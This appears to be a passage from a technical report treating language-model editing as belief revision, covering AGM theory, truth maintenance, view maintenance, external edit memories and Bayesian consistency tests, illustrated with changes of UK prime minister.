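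The postulates restrict how one may revise beliefs but don't determine a unique result (Aravanis, 2025, *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*). Choosing one result also requires a ranking of the beliefs. In one common version of AGM, this ranking is called epistemic entrenchment, and the least entrenched beliefs are given up first. Gärdenfors suggested that laws of nature should usually be more entrenched than single facts, because laws explain more.

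Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, point out that the theory offers little guidance on how to obtain such a ranking from users, data or experts. One could rank facts by degree of belief, but that requires mutually consistent probabilities. They add that exact revision is intractable in the worst case and so infeasible for large applications.

The postulate that K * p must contain p is also controversial, since some claims should be rejected. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a variant called screened revision, in which certain core beliefs are immune to revision and a request that contradicts them changes nothing. This would let a ranked editor refuse requests.

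### When the record was wrong and when the world changed

The AGM postulates fit some edits better than others. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon explain why in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), a chapter in Gärdenfors's collection *Belief Revision*. They distinguish revision, which takes in new information about a world that hasn't changed, from update, which brings stored beliefs into line with a world that has. They argue that the AGM postulates need drastic changes to describe update.

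Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, illustrates the difference between revision and update with two rooms, A and B. An observer believes that the lights are either on in both rooms or off in both. If a photograph shows that the light in B is on, and nobody has entered either room, then the light in A must be on too. This is revision, because the photograph rules out one of the two possibilities. Suppose instead that a robot enters B and its movement triggers the light switch. The light in B is then on, but the light in A could be on or off. This is update, and the observer has to work out what the robot's entry would do in each of the original possibilities.

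The statement "the light in B is on" doesn't contradict the original belief in either case. AGM therefore requires the observer to keep believing that the two lights match, which is right for the photograph but wrong for the robot.

The edit from Johnson to Sunak has the same ambiguity. Suppose that the database lists Johnson as prime minister in December 2021, and a later request replaces Johnson with Sunak. The two readings agree about the present but not about the past:

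| Question | The record was wrong | The office changed hands |
|---|---|---|
| Who is prime minister after the edit? | Rishi Sunak | Rishi Sunak |
| Who was prime minister in December 2021? | Rishi Sunak | Boris Johnson |
| Who was the prime minister's spouse in December 2021? | Akshata Murty | Carrie Johnson |

McCarthy states the principle behind the right-hand column in his notes: "An event that has occurred cannot unoccur." But knowing that the world changed doesn't settle every question about the past. Liz Truss was prime minister for seven weeks between Johnson and Sunak, but the edit omits her term because it is based on Wikidata copies made two years apart. The edited model should retain the fact that Johnson was once prime minister without inferring that Sunak directly succeeded him, which would require dates in the edit request.

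Logicians disagree about how to describe update formally. *A knowledge based framework for belief change part II* (1994) finds that Katsuno and Mendelzon's version depends on strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. In *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, Herzig and Rifi compared ten update operations and found that most of them violate most of the proposed postulates. They argue that all but one of the violated postulates are undesirable. Bonanno compares the axioms for revision and update and concludes that, for a fixed set of starting beliefs, the two differ less than people usually think. An editor still has to choose between the two readings, because they give different answers about December 2021.

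In *History Matters*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) brought the distinction into model editing. They separate correcting an error from updating an outdated fact, and they call an update temporal knowledge editing if the model must also keep the old fact as history. Their test uses 8,820 sequences of dated facts, such as successive holders of an office, mostly from the public knowledge base YAGO. They edited GPT-J, a language model from 2021, and asked it about both the current fact and the earlier one.

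The weight-editing methods ROME and MEMIT almost always installed the new fact but lost the old one. After a single edit, ROME's accuracy on dated questions was 99.99% for the current fact and 2.41% for the earlier one. MEMIT's was 99.66% and 2.22%. When the questions used words such as "previous" instead of dates, both methods scored below 2% on the earlier fact.

In one example from Yin and colleagues, MEMIT changed the US president from Donald Trump to Joe Biden. The model then gave Biden as the current president, Barack Obama as the former president, and 2017 as the start of the current term. These answers would be coherent if Biden had been president since 2017, so the edit may have worked as a correction to a mistaken record, although it was meant to report a change in the world. Yin and colleagues improved performance by editing the old and new facts together, each with its dates,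 but the test remained difficult.

### Constraints and anchors for language models

In *Towards Consistent Language Models Using Declarative Constraints*, Mousavi and Termehchy (2023) propose applying database repair directly to language models. People would write formal rules about a domain, such as that every employee is a person, and the system would use them to train the model, repair it or check its output.

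The paper describes two kinds of repair. Fact-based repair finds the facts that violate a constraint and edits the weights responsible for each one. This can be slow if the constraint covers many facts, and many different repairs may satisfy it, as in a database. The paper suggests borrowing the database heuristic of keeping only the repairs that differ least from the original. Constraint-based repair would instead change the part of the network that represents the rule itself, which might be much smaller. This depends on the paper's hypothesis that models represent at least some rules in whole or in part. A model that has only memorized individual facts would have no such part to repair.

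Liu and colleagues focus on the deduction anchor described earlier, which must stay fixed while the editor draws conclusions. In their definition, the editor works out what follows from the anchor and the edit together, removes every old fact that contradicts these conclusions, and adds the edit to the remaining facts. The result is consistent only if the remaining facts don't jointly contradict the conclusions.

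The running example shows how this can fail. Suppose the edit is "Akshata Murty is the prime minister's spouse", and the rules about office and marriage count as part of the logic. The edit is consistent with "Johnson is prime minister" and with "Johnson is married to Carrie Johnson", but not with both together. With an empty anchor, the editor removes neither fact and ends up with a contradiction. If the anchor contains every fact that the edit doesn't contradict on its own, it includes both facts and so already contradicts the edit. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so either anchor would commit the model to every claim and its negation. An anchor that contains the marriages but not the office avoids this because, together with the edit, it implies that Johnson is not prime minister.

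Liu and colleagues attribute the drop in certainty they measured to such contradictions, since a language model can't assign a high probability to two conflicting answers at once. To avoid this, they replaced the bare fact with a description of an event, such as a professional violinist who discovered the piano in 2024 and is preparing a solo concert. This description makes clear that the career as a violinist really happened, so it also settles whether the edit is a revision or an update. In tests on Llama 2 and Mistral models, event descriptions made the models more certain of their answers than bare facts did, even when the questions came from the bare facts alone.

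To build their 2024 test set, EvEdit, they had GPT-3.5-turbo discard impossible edits from an existing collection of 21,918 and write events for the remaining 15,157. They evaluated 500 of these, with five questions for each event, one of which the event left unanswerable. An automatic metric scored how consistent the answers were with the edit. On answerable text-completion questions about one event at a time, the results for Llama 2 7B were as follows:

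| Method | Consistency with the edit |
|---|---|
| No edit | 0.324 |
| ROME | 0.331 |
| MEMIT | 0.334 |
| Self-Edit | 0.512 |
| Event description in the prompt | 0.726 |

ROME and MEMIT, which received the events as separate triples, barely improved on the unedited model, and the text they generated became noticeably less natural. Liu and colleagues' method, Self-Edit, trains the model to recite the event before answering. Putting the description in the prompt worked best when there was only one event. With 59 events, the most that would fit in the prompt, its score fell to 0.426, while Self-Edit scored 0.502. Self-Edit was poor at recognizing what an event leaves open, identifying only 26% of the unanswerable questions in the completion task and 32% in the question-answering task.

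These experiments support the claim that context helps, but they don't test whether the anchors were right. GPT-3.5-turbo generated both the events and the expected answers, so a high score partly reflects agreement with their built-in assumptions about what stays fixed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people could choose the anchors by hand, but the study did not try this.

### How the form of the facts affects the smallest change

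Two databases can agree on every current fact and still respond differently to the same edit. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a proposal and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob instead derives the second from the first, because he believes that Smith will vote for the proposal if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

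Before the news, Abe and Bob would have given the same answers to any question about whether the two claims were true. Similarly, a language model's answers before an edit may not reveal which facts it would treat as dependent on others. An editor that minimizes change has to assume some division into separate facts, since that division can't be determined from the answers alone.

Counting changes brings in arbitrary details as well. Suppose an editor receives a new name for the prime minister's spouse and picks the result that changes the fewest rows. The table compares Murty's case with the 2021 request for Carrie Johnson, assuming that the database still listed Johnson's former wife and had no entry for Carrie Johnson:

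| Requested spouse | Possible change | Rows changed if each marriage has one row | Rows changed if each marriage has two rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akshata Murty | Sunak takes office | 2 | 2 |
| Akshata Murty | Johnson marries Murty | 3 | 6 |
| Carrie Johnson | Johnson marries her | 2 | 4 |
| Carrie Johnson | A newcomer who is married to her takes office | 3 | 4 |

The editor gets both cases right when each marriage is stored as one row, but if each is stored as two rows, the possible changes for the 2021 request tie in size, although the facts are the same. Fagin, Ullman and Vardi avoid counting by treating one change as smaller only if its removals are a proper subset of the other's, but by that test neither change is smaller in either case. The unit of change also matters, because deleting a whole row to fix one error discards the correct values beside it. Earlier work on repairs added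 and deleted whole rows, while Wijsen's framework can also correct single entries.

The smallest change may not always be the most rational one. Aravanis describes work by Kevin Kelly showing that strict forms of minimal change can severely limit what a learner can learn, and later results in which minimal revision fails to reach the truth in some settings where other methods succeed. A series of small repairs can preserve a mistaken assumption that a larger change would have removed.

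Finally, the approach needs constraints, and no complete set appears to exist for a general-purpose language model. Some editing methods use rules mined from collections of facts, but even simple rules have exceptions. Switzerland's government is headed by a council of seven, and some countries allow a man to have several wives. If the one-to-one rule for marriage applied everywhere, an edit that correctly recorded a man's second marriage would delete his first.

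## Recording reasons and retracting what loses them

A rule of least change can preserve conclusions that have lost their basis. Suppose a system has inferred that Boris Johnson lives in Downing Street from the fact that he is prime minister. It then learns only that he has left office. No constraint forbids a former prime minister from living there, so the smallest change leaves the address as it was. Most people would drop their belief about the address, because their only reason for it no longer holds.

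A stricter account of coherence requires an edit to withdraw every derived belief that no longer has a justification, so the system must record a justification for each one.

### Doyle's truth maintenance system

Jon Doyle introduced a truth maintenance system in 1979 as one part of a larger reasoning program. The rest of the program draws inferences, and the truth maintenance system records them and works out which conclusions to believe at present. Doyle's *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (1992) gives a simplified formal version. Each piece of information is a node, which is "in" if the system believes it and "out" if it doesn't. A node that is out isn't necessarily false, since the system may just have no reason to believe it.

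A justification has an inlist, an outlist and a conclusion. It supports the conclusion when every node on the inlist is in and every node on the outlist is out. A premise has a justification with two empty lists, so nothing else can put it out. The labels must meet two conditions:

- If a justification's inlist is in and its outlist is out, its conclusion is in.
- Every node that is in has an argument behind it that doesn't run in a circle.

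The outlist lets the system assume something until contrary evidence arrives. For example, "Johnson is in office" could have "Johnson took office in 2019" on its inlist and "Johnson has left office" on its outlist. If his resignation were then recorded, the system would mark the belief as out without anyone deleting it.

Some sets of justifications allow more than one labelling. If the system should believe A unless it believes B, and B unless it believes A, it can believe either one, but not both. Doyle's system looks for the labelling closest to the previous one, but only approximately, because an exact search would be slow.

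### Retracting Johnson's premiership

In the running example, Head(UK, Johnson) is again a premise, and there are three new rules: the prime minister is a member of Parliament, the prime minister lives in Downing Street, and married couples live together. An editor now retracts Head(UK, Johnson).

| Belief | Justifications | Label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson is married to Carrie Johnson | Premise | In |
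| Johnson won a seat in Parliament in 2019 | Premise | In |
| The prime minister's spouse is Carrie Johnson | Johnson's office and marriage together | Out |
| Johnson is a member of Parliament | Johnson's office; separately, the 2019 election | In |
| Johnson lives in Downing Street | Johnson's office; separately, Carrie Johnson's address and the marriage | Out |
| Carrie Johnson lives in Downing Street | Johnson's address and the marriage | Out |

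After retracting a premise, the system uses its records to find and review every belief that depended on it, directly or through other beliefs. It keeps the belief that Johnson has a seat in Parliament because the election supports it independently, but retracts the claim about the prime minister's spouse because that claim's only justification has failed.

The two addresses show why circular arguments can't count. Each address still has a justification that cites the other, so a system that checked only one step back would keep both forever. Neither has an argument that starts outside the pair, so the system retracts both.

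The system keeps the old conclusions about Johnson and their justifications. If the editor later restores Johnson to office, the system can relabel those conclusions without repeating the inferences.

### Tracing a contradiction back to an assumption

Retraction is a forward problem because the editor names the base fact that changed. The system handles backward requests with dependency-directed backtracking.

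Suppose the system assumes that Johnson is still prime minister and still married to Carrie Johnson, each until there is evidence otherwise. It then receives a reliable report that the prime minister's spouse is Murty. The system has already derived that the spouse is Carrie Johnson, so the reasoning program marks the two claims as a contradiction. The backtracker follows the justifications behind the contradiction to the two assumptions and picks one to give up. If it picks the assumption about Johnson's office, it puts that assumption out by adding a new justification for "Johnson has left office", which cites the report and the marriage.

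The records, like the rule of least change, don't determine which of the two to retract. Doyle explains that the backtracker gives priority to assumptions that don't depend on other assumptions, but here both candidates meet that condition. The backtracker also never removes a premise, so if an editor had entered Johnson's office and marriage as premises, the contradiction would remain.

De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, criticizes Doyle's design for working with only one consistent set of beliefs at a time, which makes it hard for a program to compare two equally plausible solutions or return to an earlier state after trying another. De Kleer's version labels each belief with the sets of assumptions sufficient to derive it. It keeps only the smallest sets, removes any that lead to a contradiction, and records contradictory combinations as "nogoods".

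Consider four assumptions for the running example:

- J: Johnson is in office.
- S: Sunak is in office.
- M: Sunak is married to Murty.
- W: Johnson is married to Murty.

Because only one person can hold the office and marriage is one-to-one, {J, S} and {M, W} are nogoods. The belief that Murty is the prime minister's spouse has the label {S, M} or {J, W}. These two sets are the two translations of the backward request from the start of the report, and the system can keep both until someone chooses one.

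Checking a belief is simple once the labels exist. It holds under any consistent set of assumptions that contains one of the sets in its label. To change the prime minister, the program checks beliefs against a different set of assumptions and doesn't need to delete anything. However, n assumptions allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, and de Kleer notes that the method does extra work when a program needs only one solution. An editor could use it for a few doubtful facts, but it would hardly be practical for everything a language model has learned.

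### Delete and rederive

In 1983, Doyle described reason maintenance as revising database states by tracing records of earlier inferences. Materialized views, which are stored copies of query results, must be revised in the same way when facts are deleted. This doesn't require a separate record of each inference, because the system can use the rules that define a view to work out what a deleted fact supported.

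Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian (1993), in *Maintaining Views Incrementally*, presented algorithms for updating stored views without recomputing them. Hu, Motik and Horrocks (2017), in *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations*, trace the method called delete and rederive to that paper. It works as follows:

1. Delete every derived fact that depended on the removed fact, even if it has other support.
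2. Check each of these facts against what remains, and restore those that still have a derivation.
3. Add any new base facts, and derive everything that follows from them and from the restored facts.

When the database deletes Head(UK, Johnson), the first step removes all four derived facts in the table above, including Johnson's seat in Parliament. The second step restores the seat because it also follows from the election. It can't restore either address, because each depends on the other and both have been removed.

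Gupta and colleagues also proposed a method that avoids deleting too much and then repairing the damage. It counts the derivations of each fact and deletes the fact when its count reaches zero. When the count for the seat in Parliament falls from two to one, the method correctly keeps the seat. The count for Johnson's address also falls to one, but the remaining derivation is circular, so the method wrongly keeps the address. Hu and colleagues explain that counting alone can't handle recursive rules, in which a fact can contribute to its own derivation.

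Rederiving can take more work than computing the view in the first place. In an example adapted from Hu and colleagues, each of n people belongs to a shared club and to a private club of their own, and a view lists pairs of clubs with a common member. Computing the view takes work proportional to n. If everyone leaves their private club, the database may have to search all n members of the shared club once for each private club, which takes work proportional to n². Hu and colleagues reduced this work by combining delete and rederive with counts for the nonrecursive derivations. Their combined methods were usually much faster than the originals, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

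### Should a belief go when its reasons go?

Philosophers disagree about whether a belief becomes irrational just because it has lost its reasons. According to foundations theories, one should hold a derived belief only while a noncircular argument from basic beliefs supports it. According to coherence theories, one may keep it as long as it fits with one's other beliefs, however it was formed. After the retraction, one should give up the belief that Johnson's address is in Downing Street under a foundations theory, but may keep it under a simple coherence theory.

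The case for coherence theories starts with experiments showing that people rarely remember why they believe something, and often keep a belief after its original evidence has been discredited. Gilbert Harman concluded that people don't track their justifications, and argued that they may keep a belief unless they have a special reason to give it up. Most people, for example, can't say where they learned that Paris is the capital of France, but it would be absurd for them to stop believing it. Peter Gärdenfors added that keeping track of sources takes far more effort than it is worth, because a justification is seldom withdrawn.

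Doyle replies that a program need not imitate human memory if another method works better. The argument that recording reasons takes too many resources also leaves out the resources the alternative needs. When justifications have no outlists, updating beliefs after a change takes, at worst, time proportional to the cube of the number of beliefs involved. Gärdenfors's own approach, revision by epistemic entrenchment, can take exponential time even when the ranking of beliefs is fixed, and new inferences may change that ranking.

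Gärdenfors argued that such a ranking can replace recorded reasons. In one example, someone believes that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing a hat, then gives up the belief about the rain. If rain is Oscar's only reason for wearing the hat, they should give up the belief about the hat too. The ranking can produce this result by placing "if Oscar is wearing a hat, it is raining" above "if it isn't raining, Oscar is wearing a hat anyway". A coherence theory with the right ranking could drop Johnson's address in the same way.

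The definition of a reason that Gärdenfors discusses can miss reasons when a belief has several independent ones. It counts one belief as a reason for another if giving up the first always means giving up the second. Suppose we believe that Johnson has a seat in Parliament both because he is prime minister and because he won his election. We would keep the belief about his seat after giving up either of the other two, so the definition counts neither as a reason for it. Doyle's justifications can represent both.

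The two sides differ less than this suggests. Doyle points out that a justification can express Harman's principle by supporting a belief until someone directly challenges it. The belief about Johnson's address would survive the retraction if it had such a justification. The designer must then decide which beliefs should persist by default, much as the designer of a view decides what to hold constant.

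For model editing, foundations theories are more convincing about conclusions drawn from edited facts. Gärdenfors's point that justifications are seldom withdrawn doesn't apply, because each edit may remove a fact that supported others. But a strict foundations theory would leave a language model with almost no beliefs, since training doesn't record reasons for any of them. A workable compromise is to keep what the model learned in training by default, and to record justifications for edits and for the conclusions drawn from them.

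### MeLLo and ERASE

Since weights carry no justifications, people who favor this approach usually keep edits in an external memory. MeLLo, a method from Zhong and colleagues, stores each edit as a sentence. For the question "Who is married to the British prime minister?", it works roughly as follows:

1. The model writes a first subquestion, "Who is the British prime minister?", and gives its own tentative answer, Boris Johnson.
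2. A search program retrieves the stored edit closest in meaning to the subquestion, in this case that the British prime minister is Rishi Sunak.
3. The model compares the two. They conflict, so it replaces Johnson with Sunak.
4. It asks who is married to Sunak, and answers Akshata Murty. The search again returns the closest edit, but this one doesn't contradict the answer, so the answer stands.

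MeLLo keeps no justifications. It avoids needing them by deriving the answer afresh each time, as a database does with an ordinary view.

Zhong and colleagues tested MeLLo on multi-hop questions about invented edits and about real changes in the world. They applied the edits for one test case at a time or for many cases together. The table gives the percentage of cases answered correctly, counting a case as correct if the answer to any of its three phrasings was right. For comparison, the last row shows results from editing the model's weights, using MEMIT for the invented edits and MEND, which trains a second network to produce weight changes, for the real ones.

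| Method and model | Invented, one case | Invented, 3,000 cases | Real, one case | Real, 1,868 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo, GPT-J | 38.9 | 14.2 | 85.9 | 30.7 |
| MeLLo, Vicuna-7B | 38.7 | 10.0 | 84.4 | 51.3 |
| MeLLo, GPT-3.5 | 52.1 | 30.9 | 91.1 | 85.5 |
| Weight edit, GPT-J | 11.8 | 5.4 | 38.2 | 4.6 |

With the same model, MeLLo did far better than the weight edits. Its scores fell as the memory grew, though with GPT-3.5 they fell by less than six points on the real changes. A larger memory gives the search more chances to return the wrong edit, and a multi-hop answer may need several edits.

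ERASE, which Belinda Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps a store of facts taken from documents. When someone adds a document, a language model checks related entries and rewrites or deletes those that the new text has made false. This resembles delete and rederive, except that the model identifies the affected entries without a recorded rule or justification to follow.

### A dependency map for conversations

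*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that comes closer to Doyle's. The new system checks whether a language model's next statement in a conversation depends on anything the speakers have abandoned. A language model reads each utterance and classifies it as one or more of eight operations, such as observing, hypothesizing or revising. A conventional program then updates a map that records each claim, the claims it depends on and whether it still stands.

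To check a statement, the program starts from the matching claim in the map and follows its dependencies backward. It accepts the statement only if every claim it reaches still stands. To find what a retraction affects, it follows the dependencies forward. Both searches take time at most proportional to the size of the map, and neither calls a language model. In tests on conversations of up to 2,000 turns, a retraction query took less than half a microsecond.

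Following every link from the retracted claim found exactly the right set of dependent claims in all 64 test scenarios where the correct dependencies were known. Looking only one step away did so in 13. GPT-4o also found the right set in all 64 when it received only the relevant chain of about 550 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and in 61 when it received the full record of 51,000 tokens. A capable model can therefore trace the dependencies itself if it has a good record, though this takes much more computation.

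The map also helped models answer questions about changing facts. One test presents a long stream of facts, 35% to 40% of which later entries replace, and then asks about the current values. He and colleagues compared their system with ordinary retrieval, which gave the model the 50 most similar facts, both old and new. Across five models, accuracy on multi-hop questions was 4% to 13% with retrieval and 64% to 74% with the map. For most of the questions that the map could not support, the expected answer itself relied on an outdated fact, so part of the remaining error comes from the test.

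For these results, the benchmark supplied the updates in structured form. When GPT-4o extracted them from raw text instead, accuracy on shorter streams changed by at most 1.5 percentage points for the three models tested. But those streams consist of short, explicit facts, and the gains were smaller in open-ended conversations. On questions where a speaker had later revised a premise, the average score rose from 0.202 with retrieval to 0.249 with the map. The map gave no advantage on questions where every premise still held.

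Successive revisions remained difficult. In a logic test with seven edits in a row, GPT-4o answered correctly after every edit in 16% of scenarios on its own, 24% with retrieval and 35% with the map. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better with or without such help.

### Where external records fall short

An external memory helps only if the system sends it the right query. If MeLLo treats "Who is married to the British prime minister?" as a single step, the model may answer "Carrie Johnson" from its training. The nearest edit, which states that Sunak is prime minister, doesn't directly contradict that answer. To detect the conflict, the model would have to infer that Carrie Johnson isn't married to Sunak, and splitting the question was meant to make that reasoning explicit. The GPT-3.5 results suggest that stronger models follow the procedure more reliably. Systems that store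 facts as triples can follow links from one entity to the next instead of searching for similar sentences.

A second edit to the same fact can leave the first one in memory. If the memory contains both "The British prime minister is Rishi Sunak" and "The British prime minister is Andy Burnham", a search could return either. The obvious remedy is to replace any earlier entry that has the same subject and relation as the new one, at least for relations that allow only one object.

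Replacing entries this way doesn't help with a derived fact. Suppose someone had corrected the model by storing "The prime minister's spouse is Akshata Murty" while Sunak was in office. The later edit naming Burnham as prime minister concerns a different relation, so it would leave this entry in place, and the system could keep naming Murty instead of Marie-France van Heel. A justification linking the entry to Sunak's premiership would have caused the system to retract it. ERASE might also catch the outdated entry if the model detects the connection when the news about Burnham arrives.

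The memory can also conflict with the weights, which still contain the old fact. The model may use that fact whenever the system doesn't consult the memory, for instance while drafting a speech that mentions the prime minister only in passing. Such an edit is incomplete under the working definition of a belief as a claim used across questions and tasks. Defenders can reply that the belief belongs to the whole system and that every task should go through the memory. They can also argue that memory has an advantage over weight edits, because removing an entry leaves the original weights in place and so restores the model's earlier behavior exactly.

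The most serious difficulty is unrecorded dependencies. He and colleagues prove that their program finds every claim linked to a retracted one, but the proof covers only links in the map, and a language model has to create those links from ordinary speech. In a 13-turn conversation between engineers, Claude Sonnet 4, the best model tested, identified exactly the right operations in 63% of turns. On the four turns where the status of claims or the speakers' awareness changed, GPT-4o scored highest, at 50%.

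The form of the record also matters, because in He and colleagues' map a claim fails the check if any of its recorded supports no longer holds. If the map listed Johnson's seat in Parliament once, with both his premiership and his election as supports, the claim would fail when he left office. It would survive only if the map held two separate arguments for it. Doyle's system represents alternative justifications directly, but it too depends on the reasoning program to supply them.

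A model can memorize a derived answer directly during training, so there may be no inference to record for facts learned that way. An editor could ask a language model to propose likely dependencies and store them as justifications, starting with the relations that change most often. This would make the record more useful, but its completeness would depend on the same kind of model whose beliefs the editor is trying to keep coherent.

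## Matching the probabilities of a rational agent

A justification in Doyle's system either holds or fails, but many facts only make other facts more or less likely. Suppose a model has learned that someone studied at a school of architecture and works as an architect, and an editor changes the school to a law school. The edit doesn't determine the person's occupation, because law graduates do many kinds of work, but it makes "lawyer" a better guess than "architect". If the model still gave "architect" the same probability, it would violate no integrity constraint, but its probabilities would not reflect the new evidence.

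In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that model editing is essentially belief revision. AGM covers only full belief, in which one either accepts a claim or doesn't, so they take a Bayesian agent as their standard. Such an agent gives every claim a credence between 0 and 1 and updates its credences by the rules of probability when it gets new evidence. On this view, an edit is coherent if the edited model's probabilities match those of a Bayesian agent who had the same information and then learned the new fact.

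The usual argument for this standard uses bets. Suppose someone gives 60% to "Sunak is prime minister" and 50% to "Johnson is prime minister", and treats these credences as fair prices. They would pay 60 pence for a bet that returns £1 if Sunak is in office, and 50 pence for the same bet on Johnson. At most one of the bets can win, so they pay £1.10 and get back no more than £1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Nobody can construct one against an agent whose credences obey the rules of probability.

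Tests of ripple effects and multi-hop questions mostly cover consequences that are certain to follow from an edit. Testing consequences that are only likely requires knowing their probabilities, which people can't easily supply. In an example from Hase and colleagues, a model is told that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate. The model should then change its credence that the species is venomous, but it is hard to say by how much. Experts may disagree, and if they split into two groups, the average of their estimates represents neither group.

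### A small world with known probabilities

To get exact answers, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world from Wikidata facts and trained a language model on nothing else. They took ten relations and paired them so that one fact affects the probability of another:

- A person's place of education affects their occupation.
- Place of birth affects citizenship.
- Playing position affects sports team.
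- A sport affects the time zone.
- The kind of thing an entity is affects its country.

They chose the pairs by how often the relations occur together in Wikidata, which explains the odd link between sports and time zones.

The training text consists of simple statements such as "Arthur Green educated at GT School of Architecture". Each fact has ten such statements, some of them deliberately wrong, but at least six name the correct object. About 20% of the facts depend on another fact, and their objects were drawn from the pattern in Wikidata. For example, a person's occupation was drawn from the occupations of people who had attended the same school. The text also labels statements as true or false and combines some of them with "and", "or" and "not". The corpus has 204 million tokens and covers 100,000 true facts.

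The language model had 83 million parameters and trained on the corpus for about five passes. By the end, it reproduced more than 90% of the facts.

A second, purely statistical model played the part of the rational agent. This Categorical-Dirichlet model works by counting. It starts with one imaginary observation of every possible object and adds one for each statement in the corpus. If K objects are possible, and n of the N statements about a subject and relation name object o, then

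p(o) = (1 + n) / (K + N).

Suppose there are only three schools, A, B and C. Six of the ten statements about a person's education name A, and four name B. The probability of A is (1 + 6)/(3 + 10) = 7/13, or 54%. B gets 5/13, and C gets 1/13 although no statement mentions it.

Hase and colleagues count an edit as a number of extra observations. In the results they report, this is the smallest number that brings the new fact to a probability of at least 95%. If the new fact is that the person attended C, the number is 227, because (1 + 227)/(13 + 227) = 228/240 = 95%.

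For a dependent fact such as occupation, the statistical model averages over the possible schools, weighting each by its probability:

p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school), summed over all schools.

Suppose that 70% of A's graduates are architects, along with 40% of B's and 10% of C's, and that all the others are politicians. The edit then has these effects:

| | School A | School B | School C | Architect | Politician |
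|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 54% | 38% | 8% | 54% | 46% |
| After the edit | 3% | 2% | 95% | 12% | 88% |

The edit mentioned only a school, but the best guess about the person's occupation should change from architect to politician.

This standard depends on the statistical model. The imaginary observations matter little with three schools, but with 1,000 schools the same ten statements would give A a probability of 7/1,010, or about 0.7%. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that other Bayesian models are possible, such as one in which evidence about Harvard graduates also informs predictions about Yale graduates.

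The formula also covers only the forward problem. It bases the probability that someone attended a given school only on statements about schools, so an edit to their occupation doesn't affect the probabilities for their education. A full Bayesian agent would reason in both directions, since learning that someone is an architect makes it more likely that they attended a school of architecture.

### What the edits changed

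Hase and colleagues edited the language model with LoRA, a finetuning method that adds a small trainable correction to selected weight matrices. They limited each correction to rank one (the product of one column and one row of numbers), which made the method very similar to ROME. Each edit took 40 training steps.

The table shows the results for edits that should change the answer to a dependent question. Accuracy is how often the language model's top answer matched the statistical model's. The error is the average gap between the two models' probabilities.

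| Fact tested | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Dependent fact, same subject | 97% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Same relation, another subject | 91% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Another relation and subject | 98% | 98% | 0.34 | 0.34 |

In one example, the edit changed Grace Stone Coates's place of education to San Salvador University. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the edited model did not make this inference.

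The edits apparently left dependent answers unchanged, whether or not they should have changed. The fall from 97% to 1% was measured only on edits that change the right answer, so a model that kept giving its old answers would score close to zero. In a separate set of edits, which restored true facts that the model had failed to learn, the dependent answers were already right, and 97% of them stayed right. The fall therefore doesn't mean that the edits damaged what the model had learned about occupations. The edits would have scored very well on the usual tests of reliability and locality.

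The model may also have reached 97% before editing by memorizing each person's occupation separately, in which case there was no dependency for an edit to propagate through.

Hase and colleagues also checked whether the model's probabilities were consistent with each other. For example, the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1.

| Two quantities that should be equal | Average gap before | Average gap after |
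|---|---|---|
| The probability of an object, and the probability that the full statement is "true" | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| The probability of a statement, and 1 minus the probability of its negation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| The probability of "A and B", and the value computed from A and B separately | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| The probability of "A or B", and the value computed from A and B separately | 0.21 | 0.21 |

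The last two calculations assume that A and B are independent, which the rules of probability don't require. The assumption is reasonable for most pairs here because B was a random statement. The model failed all four checks before any editing, so the failures are better evidence about the model than about editing. It had memorized the training sentences that contained "and", "or" and "not" but did not seem to have learned what the words mean. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their model is small and lacks abilities that larger models have, including some basic logic, and that edits to a larger model might work better.

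### Earlier small models and newer large ones

Small models with more conventional training were inconsistent too. In *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models* (2023, first released in 2021), Hase, Diab and colleagues tested models of about 100 million parameters before editing them. Paraphrases of the same question got the same answer 69.5% of the time on one dataset and 25.8% on another. When a model correctly labeled a claim true, such as that a viper is a vertebrate, it also got an implied claim right, such as that a viper has a brain, 85.6% of the time. A model that labels the second claim false should also label the first false, but the models did so only 16.5% of the time.

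Hase and colleagues then drew belief graphs. They changed a model's answer to one claim, recorded which other answers changed, and drew an arrow to each of those claims. One of the two graphs had 10,444 claims and 1.88 million arrows, or about 180 per claim. They found no clear reason why some claims affected each other and others did not. Some claims behaved like core beliefs, since changing one altered hundreds of other answers. When changing claim A changed claim B, and changing B changed claim C, changing A changed C only 67% of the time in one graph and 24% in the other.

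Newer and larger models handle evidence much better when it appears in the prompt. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) studied models that had only been pretrained. They measured, for example, how much a stated preference for "social observers" changed the odds that a speaker's favorite author was Jane Austen rather than William Shakespeare, and compared this with the change that Bayes' theorem required given the model's own probabilities. The correlation between the two rose with model size, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14.8 billion parameters. Every model changed its odds too little, and even the Qwen model changed them by only about half the required amount.

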